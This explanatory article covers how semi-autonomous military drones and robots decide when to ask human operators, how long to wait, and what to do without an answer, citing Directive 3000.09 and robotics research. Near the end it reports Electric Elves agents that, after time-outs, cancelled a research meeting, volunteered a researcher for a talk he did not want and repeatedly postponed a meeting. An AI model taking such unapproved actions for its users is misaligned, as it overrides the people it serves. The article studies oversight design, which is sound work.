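# When Military Drones and Ground Robots Ask Their Operators: Delay, Lost Links and Overload

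## Semi-autonomous systems and the round trip of a query

A semi-autonomous military vehicle is an uncrewed aircraft or ground vehicle whose software does much of the work while a person elsewhere makes some of the decisions. The software may hold an altitude, follow a road or keep a camera on a moving truck. The person sets the goal, handles situations the software cannot and, if the vehicle carries weapons, usually decides on the use of force. When the software needs that person's input, the vehicle sends a query, which is a request for a decision, permission or information.

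In a hypothetical case, a ground robot is carrying batteries along a farm track to an observation post. Its operator, a sergeant two kilometers away, is also looking after two other robots. Around a bend, the robot's sensors detect a heap of rubble that is not on its map, and the software finds no way past within the strip that engineers have cleared of mines. The robot stops and sends the sergeant a picture with three options: wait, turn back, or go around the rubble on the left. The sergeant is busy with another robot and does not open the message right away. After opening it, the sergeant still cannot approve the detour, because only the platoon leader can allow a vehicle to leave the cleared strip. Meanwhile, a truck is coming up the same track.

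Escalation means passing an unanswered or difficult query to another person or a higher authority, as the sergeant must do here. It can also mean moving to a planned fallback. The robot's default action is what it does if no answer comes in time. People set this action beforehand, and it may be to hold, stop, return or continue. In this example, the robot backs up to the last wide place in the track.

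### Ways of sharing control

The sergeant could also drive the robot by hand. Teleoperation is direct, continuous remote control by a person watching the vehicle's sensor images. It needs a command link to carry orders to the vehicle and a return link to carry back its images and status. A teleoperated vehicle rarely needs to send queries because the operator is already making every choice.

In supervisory control, the machine does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets goals and handles exceptions. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) describe a cycle in which the operator plans a task, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when the plan ends or the computer needs help, and learns from the result. Queries belong to the intervening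 stage. They compare the operator to an air traffic controller, who can handle many aircraft because the pilots do the flying. The two forms of control can alternate within one mission. The sergeant might steer the robot around the rubble by hand for half a minute and then give the driving back to the software.

Systems under supervisory control differ in what happens between a machine's proposal and its action. Mitchell and colleagues use a ten-level scale from the engineers Sheridan and Verplank, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the person. At level 5, called management by consent, the computer proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. At level 6, called management by exception, the computer goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. If the sergeant doesn't respond to a proposed detour, the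 robot stays at the rubble under management by consent, but under management by exception it leaves the cleared strip when the timer runs out, even if the sergeant has not yet seen the picture.

Operators do not always use the two schemes as designers expect. Mitchell and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which people supervised two or four simulated aircraft. Operators using management by exception tended to carry out the computer's recommendation themselves before the timer expired, and the experimenters at first found no significant difference in performance or workload between the schemes. A single vehicle can also use both schemes, for instance choosing its route under management by exception but firing only with the operator's consent.

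### The US categories

For weapons, the US government draws its lines elsewhere. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, contains three definitions:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system, once active, has the intended function of engaging only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once active, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
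- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one that lets operators step in and end an engagement before damage reaches an unacceptable level.

Operator-supervised weapons are therefore a subset of autonomous weapons, not a category between autonomous and semi-autonomous. A person watches them and can stop them, but the weapons select the target.

The Department allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and home in on them, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The classification does not depend on how well the vehicle drives or flies. A robot that crosses ten kilometers of forest unaided is semi-autonomous if it fires only at targets its operator picked, while a crude vehicle that a soldier steers by joystick carries an autonomous weapon system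 if its gun selects and fires at targets by itself. The robot with the batteries has no weapon, so the directive does not cover it.

Analysts read the directive the same way. In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, write that the test concerns the human's role in targeting, not what the system is made of. They want to extend the category to command software that chooses targets for the drones under its command. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security, bases the distinction on "target judgment" and matches the categories to two popular phrases. The semi-autonomous category roughly corresponds to a "human in the loop", who must act before the weapon does, and the operator-supervised category roughly corresponds to a "human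 on the loop", who watches and can intervene.

A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. Some cases are hard to classify. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance found it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones are the same, but the commander's choice is out of date, so if the swarm now hunts for single tanks in the area, it is doubtful whether the commander or the software selected those targets.

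The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what its users intend, so a capable weapon under tight rules can seem to fit both definitions. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone from the US company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must still make the final call to engage or abort, so crews reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous weapon. The approval rules partly resolve this ambiguity because, with some exceptions, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes must go through the senior review that the Department requires for autonomous weapons.

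Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which the directive does not define. These definitions come from the January 2023 text. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

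### The parts of the round trip

A query takes time in every category of system. The round-trip time runs from the event that prompts the query until the operator's answer takes effect on the vehicle. The table splits this time into nine parts for the robot at the rubble, using illustrative values in seconds rather than measurements.

| Part | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The sensors register the rubble and the software fails to find a way past | 3 |
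| Sending | The query and picture travel over the return link | 1 |
| Waiting in the queue | The sergeant finishes with another robot | 25 |
| Noticing | The sergeant, now free, sees the alert | 10 |
| Understanding | The sergeant studies the picture and the map | 15 |
| Deciding | The sergeant picks the detour on the left | 5 |
| Getting permission | The platoon leader hears the request and agrees | 30 |
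| Sending back | The answer travels over the command link | 1 |
| Acting | The robot plans the detour and starts to move | 2 |
| Total | | 92 |

The decision window is the time during which an answer is still of use. Suppose the robot must be moving within 80 seconds of meeting the rubble if it is to clear the track for the truck. With *T* for the round-trip time and *W* for the decision window, both counted from the same event, a query can help only if

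*T* < *W*

Here *T* is 92 seconds and *W* is 80, so the answer comes 12 seconds late. The radio accounts for 2 of the 92 seconds, and the five parts that depend on people account for 85. A link with no delay would cut the total to 90 seconds, which is still too slow. An operator with an empty queue would cut it to 67, and standing permission to leave the strip would cut it to 62. Either would be fast enough. Even if a slow relay stretched the radio delay to 5 seconds each way, the human parts would still take more than eight times as long as the radio.

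The average round trip can fall within the window even when many answers arrive too late. If the sergeant is free for half of the robot's queries and busy for the other half, and the round trip takes 67 seconds when the sergeant is free and 92 when the sergeant is busy, the mean is 79.5 seconds. That is just inside the window, but half of the answers arrive too late. Designers therefore need to know how often the round trip exceeds the window.

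A query that meets the condition may still not be worthwhile, because the answer may be wrong or no better than the default action. A late answer can be worse than none. An order to go left could reach the robot after it has backed away from the rubble, when different ground lies to its left. The simple sum also assumes that each part starts only when the one before it ends. If the sergeant calls the platoon leader while still studying the map, the round trip takes less time than the sum.

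Mitchell and colleagues divide the human part of the delay more coarsely. They add up the time a vehicle spends in the operator's queue, the time it waits while the operator works on its problem, and the time lost because the operator has not realized that it needs attention. They write that this last delay can run from seconds to minutes. It tends to be longest when performance declines gradually. For example, a robot with a slightly miscalibrated gyroscope drifts slowly off course, with no sudden event to alert the operator, and it may not send a query.

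In their experiment, where one person supervised four simulated aircraft on strike missions, this failure to notice made up most of the total waiting time. The result supports the idea that a faster radio would often leave the largest delays unchanged. It doesn't show how human and radio delays compare, though, because the total leaves out radio delay. It also leaves out the wait for a superior's permission, which is a routine step in actual strikes. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike involves three to six people for a single first-person-view drone (one that a pilot flies through its camera), and a commander decides whether to engage. Permission may take only a few seconds if the commander is beside the pilot, but it will take longer if the request has to go through a headquarters.

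In teleoperation, the operator is already watching, so waiting in a queue or for permission is mostly eliminated. But the radio delay, which measurements show varies from link to link, affects every correction. A vehicle moving at 5 meters per second with a one-second delay each way travels 10 meters between the moment its camera captures a ditch and the moment a steering command can take effect, plus the distance it covers while the operator reacts. The vehicle can end up in the ditch because of a delay that would hardly matter to the robot waiting at the rubble.

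### Delay, lost link and overload

Three different failures can leave a vehicle without a useful answer, and accounts of unmanned systems often run them together.

Delay means that the answer arrives after the decision window has closed, as in the 92-second round trip. The radio, the people or both can cause it. The solution is to shorten some part of the trip or to let the vehicle lengthen the window, for example by slowing down before it reaches the obstacle.

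A robot that loses its link cannot get an answer to its query. A lost link means that the command link, the return link or both have failed for longer than a set time. If only the command link fails, the operator can watch the robot but cannot direct it. If only the return link fails, the operator can still send orders but cannot see what the robot is doing. Radio links often drop out briefly, and the set time keeps these short dropouts from triggering the robot's default action. With a threshold of 10 seconds, an 8-second dropout counts as a delay, while a 12-second dropout counts as a lost link and triggers the default action. A lost link has severe consequences for vehicles that rely on constant control. Bondar and Mande write that most current unmanned systems fall out of the sky or drift off course once they are cut off from their operators.

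Overload occurs when the link works but no operator is free to respond. Researchers describe the load by neglect time, which is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without the operator's attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator must attend to it to restore acceptable performance. Fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can manage at acceptable performance, is higher when neglect times are long and interaction times are short. A single vehicle can also overload its operators. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the loss of a Predator drone in Bosnia in 1999 to the extra work that icing caused its operators, which pushed the wait for their attention beyond critical levels. They believe automatic flight control would have prevented the accident, but offer no supporting analysis.

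When a vehicle gets no reply to a query, the link may be lost or the operator may be overloaded. A regular signal between the two ends can distinguish these cases. If the signal keeps arriving while the query goes unanswered, the problem is with the operator, and passing the query to a second operator may help. If the signal stops, a second operator on the same link cannot be reached either, and the vehicle can only take its default action. A lost link can also lead to an overload, because queries from several vehicles may reach one operator at the same moment when the link returns.

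## How a machine decides to ask

The robot at the rubble sent its query because its software found no way forward. Often the software has a plan, and a query makes sense only if a person is likely to improve the plan enough to justify the interruption. Designers can trigger queries with fixed rules, a confidence threshold, or a comparison of the expected results of asking and of acting alone. One vehicle may use all three for different decisions.

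### Fixed rules

A fixed rule triggers a query whenever a listed event occurs, such as the vehicle reaching a boundary, a sensor failing, or the plan coming to a step reserved for a person. The rule that kept the robot inside the cleared strip works this way. So does the requirement that an operator select the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, which applies regardless of how much confidence the software assigns to its reading of the camera image.

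*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes rules for when drones involve their operators. The rules are for DroneResponse, a system the researchers are developing with emergency responders for missions such as searching a river for a drowning person. When a drone's battery runs low, the system first alerts the operator and later orders the drone home. A drone without permission to track a possible victim on its own must get a person's confirmation first. Operators can grant or withdraw such permissions during a mission, for example when the weather is unlike anything in the vision software's training data.

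Fixed rules are easy to test, and operators can learn them, but they cover only events that somebody anticipated. Discussions with the US Navy about sailors who fall overboard led the DroneResponse team to add an exception to its low-battery rule. If a drone that can float has found the sailor and no boat or other drone is nearby, it should stay until its battery fails, then land on the water and serve as a beacon instead of returning home. A fixed rule also triggers the same query whether the operator is idle or overloaded, and whether waiting is harmless or leaves the vehicle exposed to fire.

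### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold can catch problems that nobody listed in advance. The software scores its confidence in its output from 0 to 1 and asks the operator if the score falls below a set value, such as 0.9. A higher threshold produces more queries and fewer mistakes that the machine makes without asking.

Detection software often works the other way around, with a high score triggering the query. In DroneResponse, a drone raises an alert when its vision software scores an object above the threshold for a likely victim. It then starts tracking, or asks for confirmation first if its permissions are restricted. A victim who scores below the threshold triggers no query, so an operator can check every alert carefully and still never learn of the people the software missed. The same would be true of a weapon whose software alerts its operator only to high-scoring targets.

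A single threshold also applies the same standard to minor and serious decisions. A value of 0.9 may be too high for a choice between two farm tracks and too low for a choice between two damaged bridges. The right value depends on how much harm an error would do, how disruptive the interruption would be and how long the answer takes.

### Comparing the cost of asking with the cost of acting

Let *p* be the chance of an error if the machine acts alone, and *q* the chance of an error if it follows the operator's answer. *L* is the penalty for an error, *k* the penalty for interrupting the operator, and *c* the penalty for each second of waiting. *T* is the round-trip time in seconds, and the vehicle waits the whole time.

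Acting alone has an expected cost of *pL*. Asking has an expected cost of *qL* for the errors that remain, plus *k* for the interruption and *cT* for the wait. The machine should ask when

*pL* > *qL* + *k* + *cT*

Solving for *T* gives the longest wait that is worth it:

*T* < ((*p* − *q*)*L* − *k*) / *c*

Suppose a robot reaches a fork and must choose a track. The robot picks the wrong track 8% of the time and the operator 3% of the time. In arbitrary units, the loss is *L* = 100 for a wrong choice, *k* = 1 for interrupting the operator and *c* = 0.5 for each second of waiting. The average loss is 8 if the robot acts alone and 3 + 1 + 0.5*T* if it asks and waits *T* seconds, so asking is better only if the answer comes in less than 8 seconds.

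With the 92-second round trip from the rubble example, the delay alone would carry a penalty of 46 units. Asking the operator would be worthwhile only if the robot's own chance of error exceeded 50%.

The software has to estimate *p*, and in this example each percentage-point change in the estimate moves the limit by 2 seconds.

| Estimated chance of error (*p*) | Longest worthwhile wait (seconds) |
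|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 8 |
| 0.12 | 16 |
| 0.20 | 32 |

Failing to ask can do much more harm than asking needlessly. Suppose the answer takes 10 seconds, which gives asking an expected loss of 9 units. If the true *p* is 0.20 but the software estimates 0.05, the robot drives on with an expected loss of 20, which is 11 more than if it had asked. If the true *p* is 0.05 but the software estimates 0.20, the robot asks when acting would have had an expected loss of 5, so the mistake adds 4. In this example, a needless query can add at most 9 units, while a missing one can add up to 91. The software also needs a good estimate of *q*, because if fatigue doubles the operator's error rate to 6%, the 8-second limit shrinks to 2 seconds.

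The formula assumes that an answer always comes. *HARPS* (2021), a planning method for robots that use people as an extra source of information, instead assigns a fixed probability that the person responds, and it allows for wrong answers. If the probability of a response is *a*, and the robot acts on its own plan when none comes within *T* seconds, the condition becomes *a*(*p* − *q*)*L* > *k* + *cT*. If the operator at the fork answers only 60% of queries, the longest worthwhile wait falls from 8 seconds to 4, and at 20% a query is never worth sending.

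The harm done by each second of waiting also varies. In *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, Tabassum and Bai (2021) study a drone on a collision course with another aircraft, where the link to the pilot can add a delay of between 0.2 and 10 seconds. Waiting adds little risk while the other aircraft is far off, but a great deal when it is close. They compute a map that gives, for each combination of distance, relative height, speed and heading, how long the drone can wait for its pilot before the onboard system must steer clear. In 10,000 simulated encounters the map caused no near collisions, and the drone used the pilot's commands about 16% more than a drone without it. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe write in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that older methods for handing decisions to people often ignored the harm done by delay. Their own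 method plans several moves ahead in case the person does not reply.

A rule that weighs the harm of an error against the delay of asking needs a number for that harm, *L*, which makes it a poor guide to the use of force. If a designer assigned a finite value to the harm of striking the wrong house, the machine would sometimes skip the query to save time. A fixed rule that reserves the decision for a person prevents this, whatever the values of *p* and *T*.

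### The reject option and the value of information

Statisticians solved a simpler version of this problem decades ago. A classifier with a reject option can decline to label a case and leave it to someone else. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the theory to two papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. Under Chow's rule, the classifier declines when the probability of its best label falls below a threshold that depends on the penalty for declining.

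*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a rule for when a classifier should decline to choose between two labels. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and declining to choose carries a penalty of *r*, the classifier declines when the probability of the first label is between *r* and 1 − *r*. With *r* at 0.2, software that sorts tracks into passable and impassable would label a track passable if the probability that it is passable were above 0.8, label it impassable if that probability were below 0.2, and decline in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 would lead to the same label, so the estimates need to be accurate mainly near 0.2 and 0.8.

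The robot's cost rule is Chow's rule with a rejection cost that grows while the vehicle waits. Dividing the condition by *L* gives

*r* = *q* + (*k* + *cT*) / *L*

At the fork, *r* is 0.08 if the answer takes 8 seconds and 0.50 if it takes 92 seconds. At 0.50, the band disappears. The better of two options is always at least 50% likely to be right, so a robot with that link should always choose for itself.

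The value of information, a concept from decision theory, is the amount by which an answer is expected to improve the outcome, before subtracting the downsides of getting it. At the fork it is (*p* − *q*)*L*, or 5 units. An answer has value only if it could change what the machine does. If mines block the right-hand track, a question about which track to take has no value, even if the software is very unsure about the left-hand one.

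*Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) shows how software can estimate this value case by case. One model predicts the correct label, a second predicts what the person will say, and a third predicts the correct label once the person has answered. The software asks when it expects the answer to improve the result by more than the burden of asking. The burden of an interruption is harder to estimate. *Deep Value of Information Estimators for Collaborative Human-Machine Information Gathering* (2015) proposes basing it on the mental effort of switching to a new task, which rises when one operator handles many vehicles.

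*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tests whether current software makes this comparison when given explicit penalties. In the simulation, a robot arm has just failed at a task. It can carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or ask a person one question first. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one 11 and a question 3. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a vague reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. With these penalties, the arm should ask whenever its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty for a question is only 1, that limit rises to 82%. If it is 6, the limit falls to 24%, and at 10 the arm should never ask.

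Pathak and Krishna gave six open vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, the choice of whether to ask. The models have 7 to 16 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. None adjusted to the penalty for asking as the rule requires. Three always asked, whatever the penalty, and one asked in only 19% to 29% of cases even when the penalty was low. They did not test larger models.

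The robot in the experiment could also read its arm's force sensors, which carried a smaller penalty than asking a person. When an object slipped out of the gripper, a classifier could identify the cause 99% of the time from the force sensors but at most 55% of the time from camera images. Once the penalty for a question reached 6, reading the force sensors was the better choice for four of the six models. A machine that compares these penalties should therefore check its unused sensors before it interrupts anyone.

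### Calibration and unfamiliar scenes

All of these calculations depend on the software's estimate of its own reliability. Software is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the tracks it rates 90% likely to be passable should be passable. Overconfident software might give tracks that rating when only 70% of them are passable.

Two situations should lower a machine's confidence. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity, where a case fits more than one label, such as a dark patch that could be a shadow or a ditch, from novelty, where a case is unlike the training data. A road covered in fiber-optic cable from earlier drone attacks may be novel. Ambiguity usually shows up in the output because the software splits its probability between the labels. Novelty may not show up, because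 the software has to divide 100% of the probability among its categories, and an unfamiliar object can still resemble one of them more than the others. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) point out in *INSIGHT* that this division discards the amount of evidence behind each score, so a well-supported answer and a poorly supported one can get the same probability.

The cost rule then fails where help is most useful. Suppose an answer takes 5 seconds. On familiar farmland, the robot's error rate is 8% and the software estimates it correctly, so the robot asks. In a shelled village, the true error rate is 30%, but the software estimates 5%. It calculates that the robot should wait at most 2 seconds for an answer, so the robot drives on without asking. With the true error rate, the limit would have been 52 seconds. The operator gets questions only from the farmland and may take the silence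 from the village as a sign that all is well.

Experiments with robot arms have produced confidence values too unreliable to support any threshold for asking. In Pathak and Krishna's test, one model reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every grasp failure. Another reported 100 every time, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. If a robot asked its operator whenever confidence fell below 90, the first model would ask about every grasp failure and the second would never ask. Moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the answer list to the beginning cut how often one model chose it for grasp failures from 100% to between 3% and 6%.

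Unfamiliar scenes can also make a trigger ask too often. Karli and colleagues fitted help triggers to a robot arm in a toy kitchen, then moved the objects around and added new ones. All of the triggers got worse. A threshold on the software's uncertainty caught most of the cases that needed help, but it raised so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was close to chance. Software is often overconfident in new surroundings, but it can also be too uncertain, and a designer cannot tell in advance which error to correct for. A fixed rule offers partial protection because it does not depend on the confidence value. For example, the vehicle might have to ask whenever it enters a type of terrain that its developers never tested.

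Better training data for the trigger also helps. Karli and colleagues trained one trigger on runs in which an expert had marked every step that needed help, and another on runs marked only as successes or failures. The trigger trained on step-by-step marks called for help at 47% of steps in failed runs and 5% in successful ones, while the other did so at about 10% and 1%. Step-by-step marking therefore led to earlier and more frequent warnings, but also to more needless ones.

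### Robots that ask with a statistical guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that sets the threshold from observed results and does not need well-calibrated software. A language model proposes up to four next steps for a robot, and the method adds an option for anything not on the list. The model then gives each option a probability. To set the threshold, the researchers collected 400 example situations and marked the correct option in each. They checked the probability the model gave each correct option, then set the threshold low enough for the correct option to clear it in the desired share of cases, such as 85%.

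In a new situation, the robot keeps every option above the cutoff. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the person the remaining options and asks for a choice. Suppose the cutoff is 0.10 and the robot at the rubble gives 0.70 to the detour, 0.20 to turning back and 0.06 to waiting. The detour and turning back both remain, so it asks. If it gave 0.93 to the detour, only that option would remain, and the robot would take it without asking.

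With this technique, conformal prediction, a machine makes up for a poor model by asking more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with the weaker GPT-3.5, 87% of the plans were still correct, but the share of tasks on which the system asked a question rose from 67% to 86%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues connect the technique to the reject option. In a two-label problem, a prediction set containing both labels indicates that the input is ambiguous, while an empty set indicates that it is novel.

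KnowNo covers the choice of plan and assumes the robot can carry it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. Its robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and has a vision-language model compare the results with the instruction. If one result passes the cutoff, the arm acts. If several pass, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take over the controls. On a task with cups, people had to intervene in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in when they chose, and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the control software triggered the request. In straightforward cases the arm reached its target of 85%.

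Yuan and colleagues also found that the vision-language model was overconfident by default. If a user asks for a block to go into the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, the model tends to approve one even though the user may be left-handed. Prompting the model to list the user's possible intentions first reduced this overconfidence. Prompting it to reason step by step often made it ask questions in nearly every case.

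In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for asking according to how often the whole task succeeds. They train a predictor of how far the robot's next movement will be from an expert's, then run practice tasks at many thresholds and count the failures at each. They use a statistical test to discard every threshold that might miss the required success rate, and the robot uses the remaining one that produces the fewest requests. In simulation, with another trained program rather than a person answering as the expert, the method met its target in 11 of 12 settings and reached 78.9% against a target of 80% in the other.

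| Test | Target | Success without help | Success with help | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, sorting toy food | 75% | 38% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Ren and colleagues, mobile robot in a kitchen | 85% | 51% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Liu and colleagues, MiniVLA software | 35–65% | 52% | 63% | 21% of decision points |
| Liu and colleagues, π0-FAST software | 40–80% | 63% | 72% | 49% of decision points |
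| Liu and colleagues, OpenVLA software | 40–75% | 57% | 69% | 33% of decision points |

These rates of asking are high for a military operator with other work to do. A robot that needs an answer at every second decision point is close to teleoperation. Some of the gain also comes from letting the expert do more. When Liu and colleagues had the π0-FAST robot ask at random moments, average success rose from 62.8% to 65.5%. Asking equally often but at well-chosen moments raised it to 72.0%. A guarantee means that the robot will meet a chosen success rate, which may be low. On the longest tasks, the same robot asked at 66% of decision points and succeeded only 43% of the time, which still met the target of 40%.

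Some published figures on how often robots ask for help come from analysis of finished runs. *VLAConf* (2026) reports how success rises as a robot hands over to an expert program in roughly 10%, 20% or 30% of its runs. The researchers picked those runs by ranking them on the highest risk score in each complete recording, which a robot doesn't have in the middle of a run.

The guarantees depend on conditions that military operations often don't meet. KnowNo assumes that new situations come from the same mix as the 400 examples, that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out its plan and that the person answers correctly. The kitchen robot could not always carry out its plans. They were right 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but it completed only 76% of the tasks. An operator who errs 3% of the time, like the one at the fork, would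 lower the completion rate further.

The promised rate is also an average over all situations. A robot that succeeds in 90% of cases on open roads and 40% in villages meets an 85% target if one case in ten is in a village. On a mission only through villages, it succeeds 40% of the time with the same cutoff.

Researchers can partly correct for a change of surroundings. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, adjust the cutoff with unlabeled data from the new setting. This recovers some of the lost reliability but leaves more options in the set, so a robot would ask more questions. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the loss of reliability depends on how much the pattern of the robot's errors changes. A new starting point farther from the obstacles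 does little damage if the robot still fails in the same places. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses artificial data to prepare a planner for new conditions and keeps its guarantee in simulation. It leaves for future work the case where others change their behavior in response to the robot, as an enemy who learns what confuses a vehicle will.

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the method to several robots at once. Each robot keeps its own set of options and asks another robot or a user when more than one option remains.

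### What a query should contain

The wording of a query affects how long the operator takes to answer and how good the answer is. Agrawal and colleagues list questions for designers to work through with the future users of a drone system. For each point where people and drones interact, designers ask what triggers the exchange, what information the person should supply and how the drone should respond to it. A drone's explanation of itself should include the information it had, the decision it made and a reason that a person can understand. For example, a drone that reports a possible victim sends its camera image with the request for confirmation.

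Their list omits how long an answer will remain useful and what the drone will do without one. An operator with several waiting queries needs both facts to decide which to open first. For example, the operator can let a query with 20 seconds left lapse if its default action is harmless, and first open one that has 60 seconds left but a dangerous default action.

The robot at the rubble sent only a picture and three options. A complete query would also include the time of the picture, the blocked stretch marked on the map, the robot's 70-second deadline to be moving, and what the robot will do if it gets no answer. It would also include the rule that the detour needs the platoon leader's approval, so that the sergeant could call the platoon leader at once.

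A machine should offer options the person can tell apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) recommends that a robot choose its questions by how much it expects to learn from the answer, taking into account how well the person can answer. If asked to choose between two nearly identical routes, the operator may only guess, even when the question addresses the software's greatest uncertainty.

Fixed options also protect against misunderstanding. In Pathak and Krishna's experiment, one model chose the right repair 79% of the time when the simulated person named the cause in the words of the answer list, but only 54% of the time when the person described the same cause in everyday language, such as an object that kept sliding out of the fingers. Two of the four models tested this way did about equally well with both kinds of reply. The researchers studied two models' questions most closely. Those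 questions were mostly about causes the model already favored, and none simply asked what had gone wrong. A "none of these" option, as in KnowNo, lets the operator correct a query that starts from a false assumption.

These studies used robot arms, simulators and drones for emergency services, so they do not show how a fielded military system decides to ask. To understand how an armed drone or military ground robot does so, an outsider would need to know its fixed rules, its thresholds, the data used to calibrate it and how much weight its designers gave to a second of delay. The studies do not provide this information, and neither do the definitions in Directive 3000.09, which set no confidence level at which a machine must ask. The label "human in the loop" does not specify which objects the software screened out before a person saw anything.

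## Waiting, deadlines and what happens when nobody answers

After a vehicle sends a query, its software must determine how long to wait and what to do if no answer comes. The rule for whether to ask was based on a known round-trip time. In practice, the software can at best estimate this time from the operator's past responses, and sometimes the operator never answers.

In the simplest design, the machine chooses once whether to act alone or to hand the decision to a person and wait. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) describes a robot planner that works this way. After requesting help, it suspends planning while an operator drives the robot by remote control, then makes a new plan when the operator reports back. Scerri and colleagues call this design a one-shot transfer of control, and they learned how it fails by relying on it every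 day in an office.

### The assistant that cancelled meetings

Electric Elves was a civilian system that served a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software agent called Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and helped choose speakers. Friday's hardest regular task was judging whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than the software, but questions were disruptive, and while Friday waited for a reply, the other attendees were kept waiting in the meeting room.

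The first version learned from examples when to ask. It then waited indefinitely for an answer, so colleagues gathered for meetings and heard nothing. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. Performance improved, but the system still failed badly in round-the-clock use. One Friday agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose. After another time-out, a second agent volunteered Tambe, one of the researchers, for a talk he did not want to give. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, correctly applying a rule it had learned.

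The time limit stopped Friday from waiting indefinitely, but a time-out is safe only if the action that follows it is safe. After five minutes of silence, Friday had little more information than when it sent its query. It had sent the query because its own judgment was poor, yet it then acted on that judgment.

### Planning the whole sequence in advance

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single hand-over with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that continues until somebody makes the decision. They write *H* for giving the decision to the human and *A* for letting the software agent make it. *H*(5)*A* means the software asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then decides for itself. *D* stands for gaining time by changing the arrangements with the rest of the team, such as postponing a meeting. In *HDHA*, the software asks the human, gains time, asks again and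 finally decides. The general form is *eDeA*, where *e* can be any person or machine able to make the decision.

The robot at the rubble could follow *HDHA* too. It asks the sergeant and, if no answer comes, backs up to the wide place in the track. This removes the deadline because the truck can now pass. The robot then asks again with a new picture, and this second query could go to the platoon leader instead. If nobody answers, the robot turns back. The final *A* covers only what the robot may do without permission, so it never includes leaving the cleared strip.

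To compare strategies, the researchers calculate the expected utility of each one. For *HA*, let *S* be the moment at which the software takes the decision back. Let *h* be the expected quality of the human's decision and *m* that of the machine's. *W*(*t*) is the total penalty for having waited until time *t*, *f*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, and *F*(*S*) is the chance that an answer has come by *S*. If the two qualities stay constant, the expected utility is

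*EU* = ∫₀^*S* *f*(*t*) (*h* − *W*(*t*)) *dt* + (1 − *F*(*S*)) (*m* − *W*(*S*))

The integral covers cases where the human answers in time, and the last term covers cases where the software has to decide. A *D* action adds a fixed penalty but sets the clock of *W* back.

No strategy is best in every situation. In a test with randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. When waiting carried little penalty, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the most capable decision-maker and leave it there. When the penalty rose quickly, it was usually best to give that decision-maker a brief chance to decide and then act.

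Friday computed its strategies with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chances of what follows and the rewards. A standard algorithm finds the best action for every situation. The model for one meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed in details such as the time left, the user's location and whether the user had answered. Location mattered because users took about five minutes to answer at their workstations but an hour on a handheld device. When a user left the office, Friday could switch strategies.

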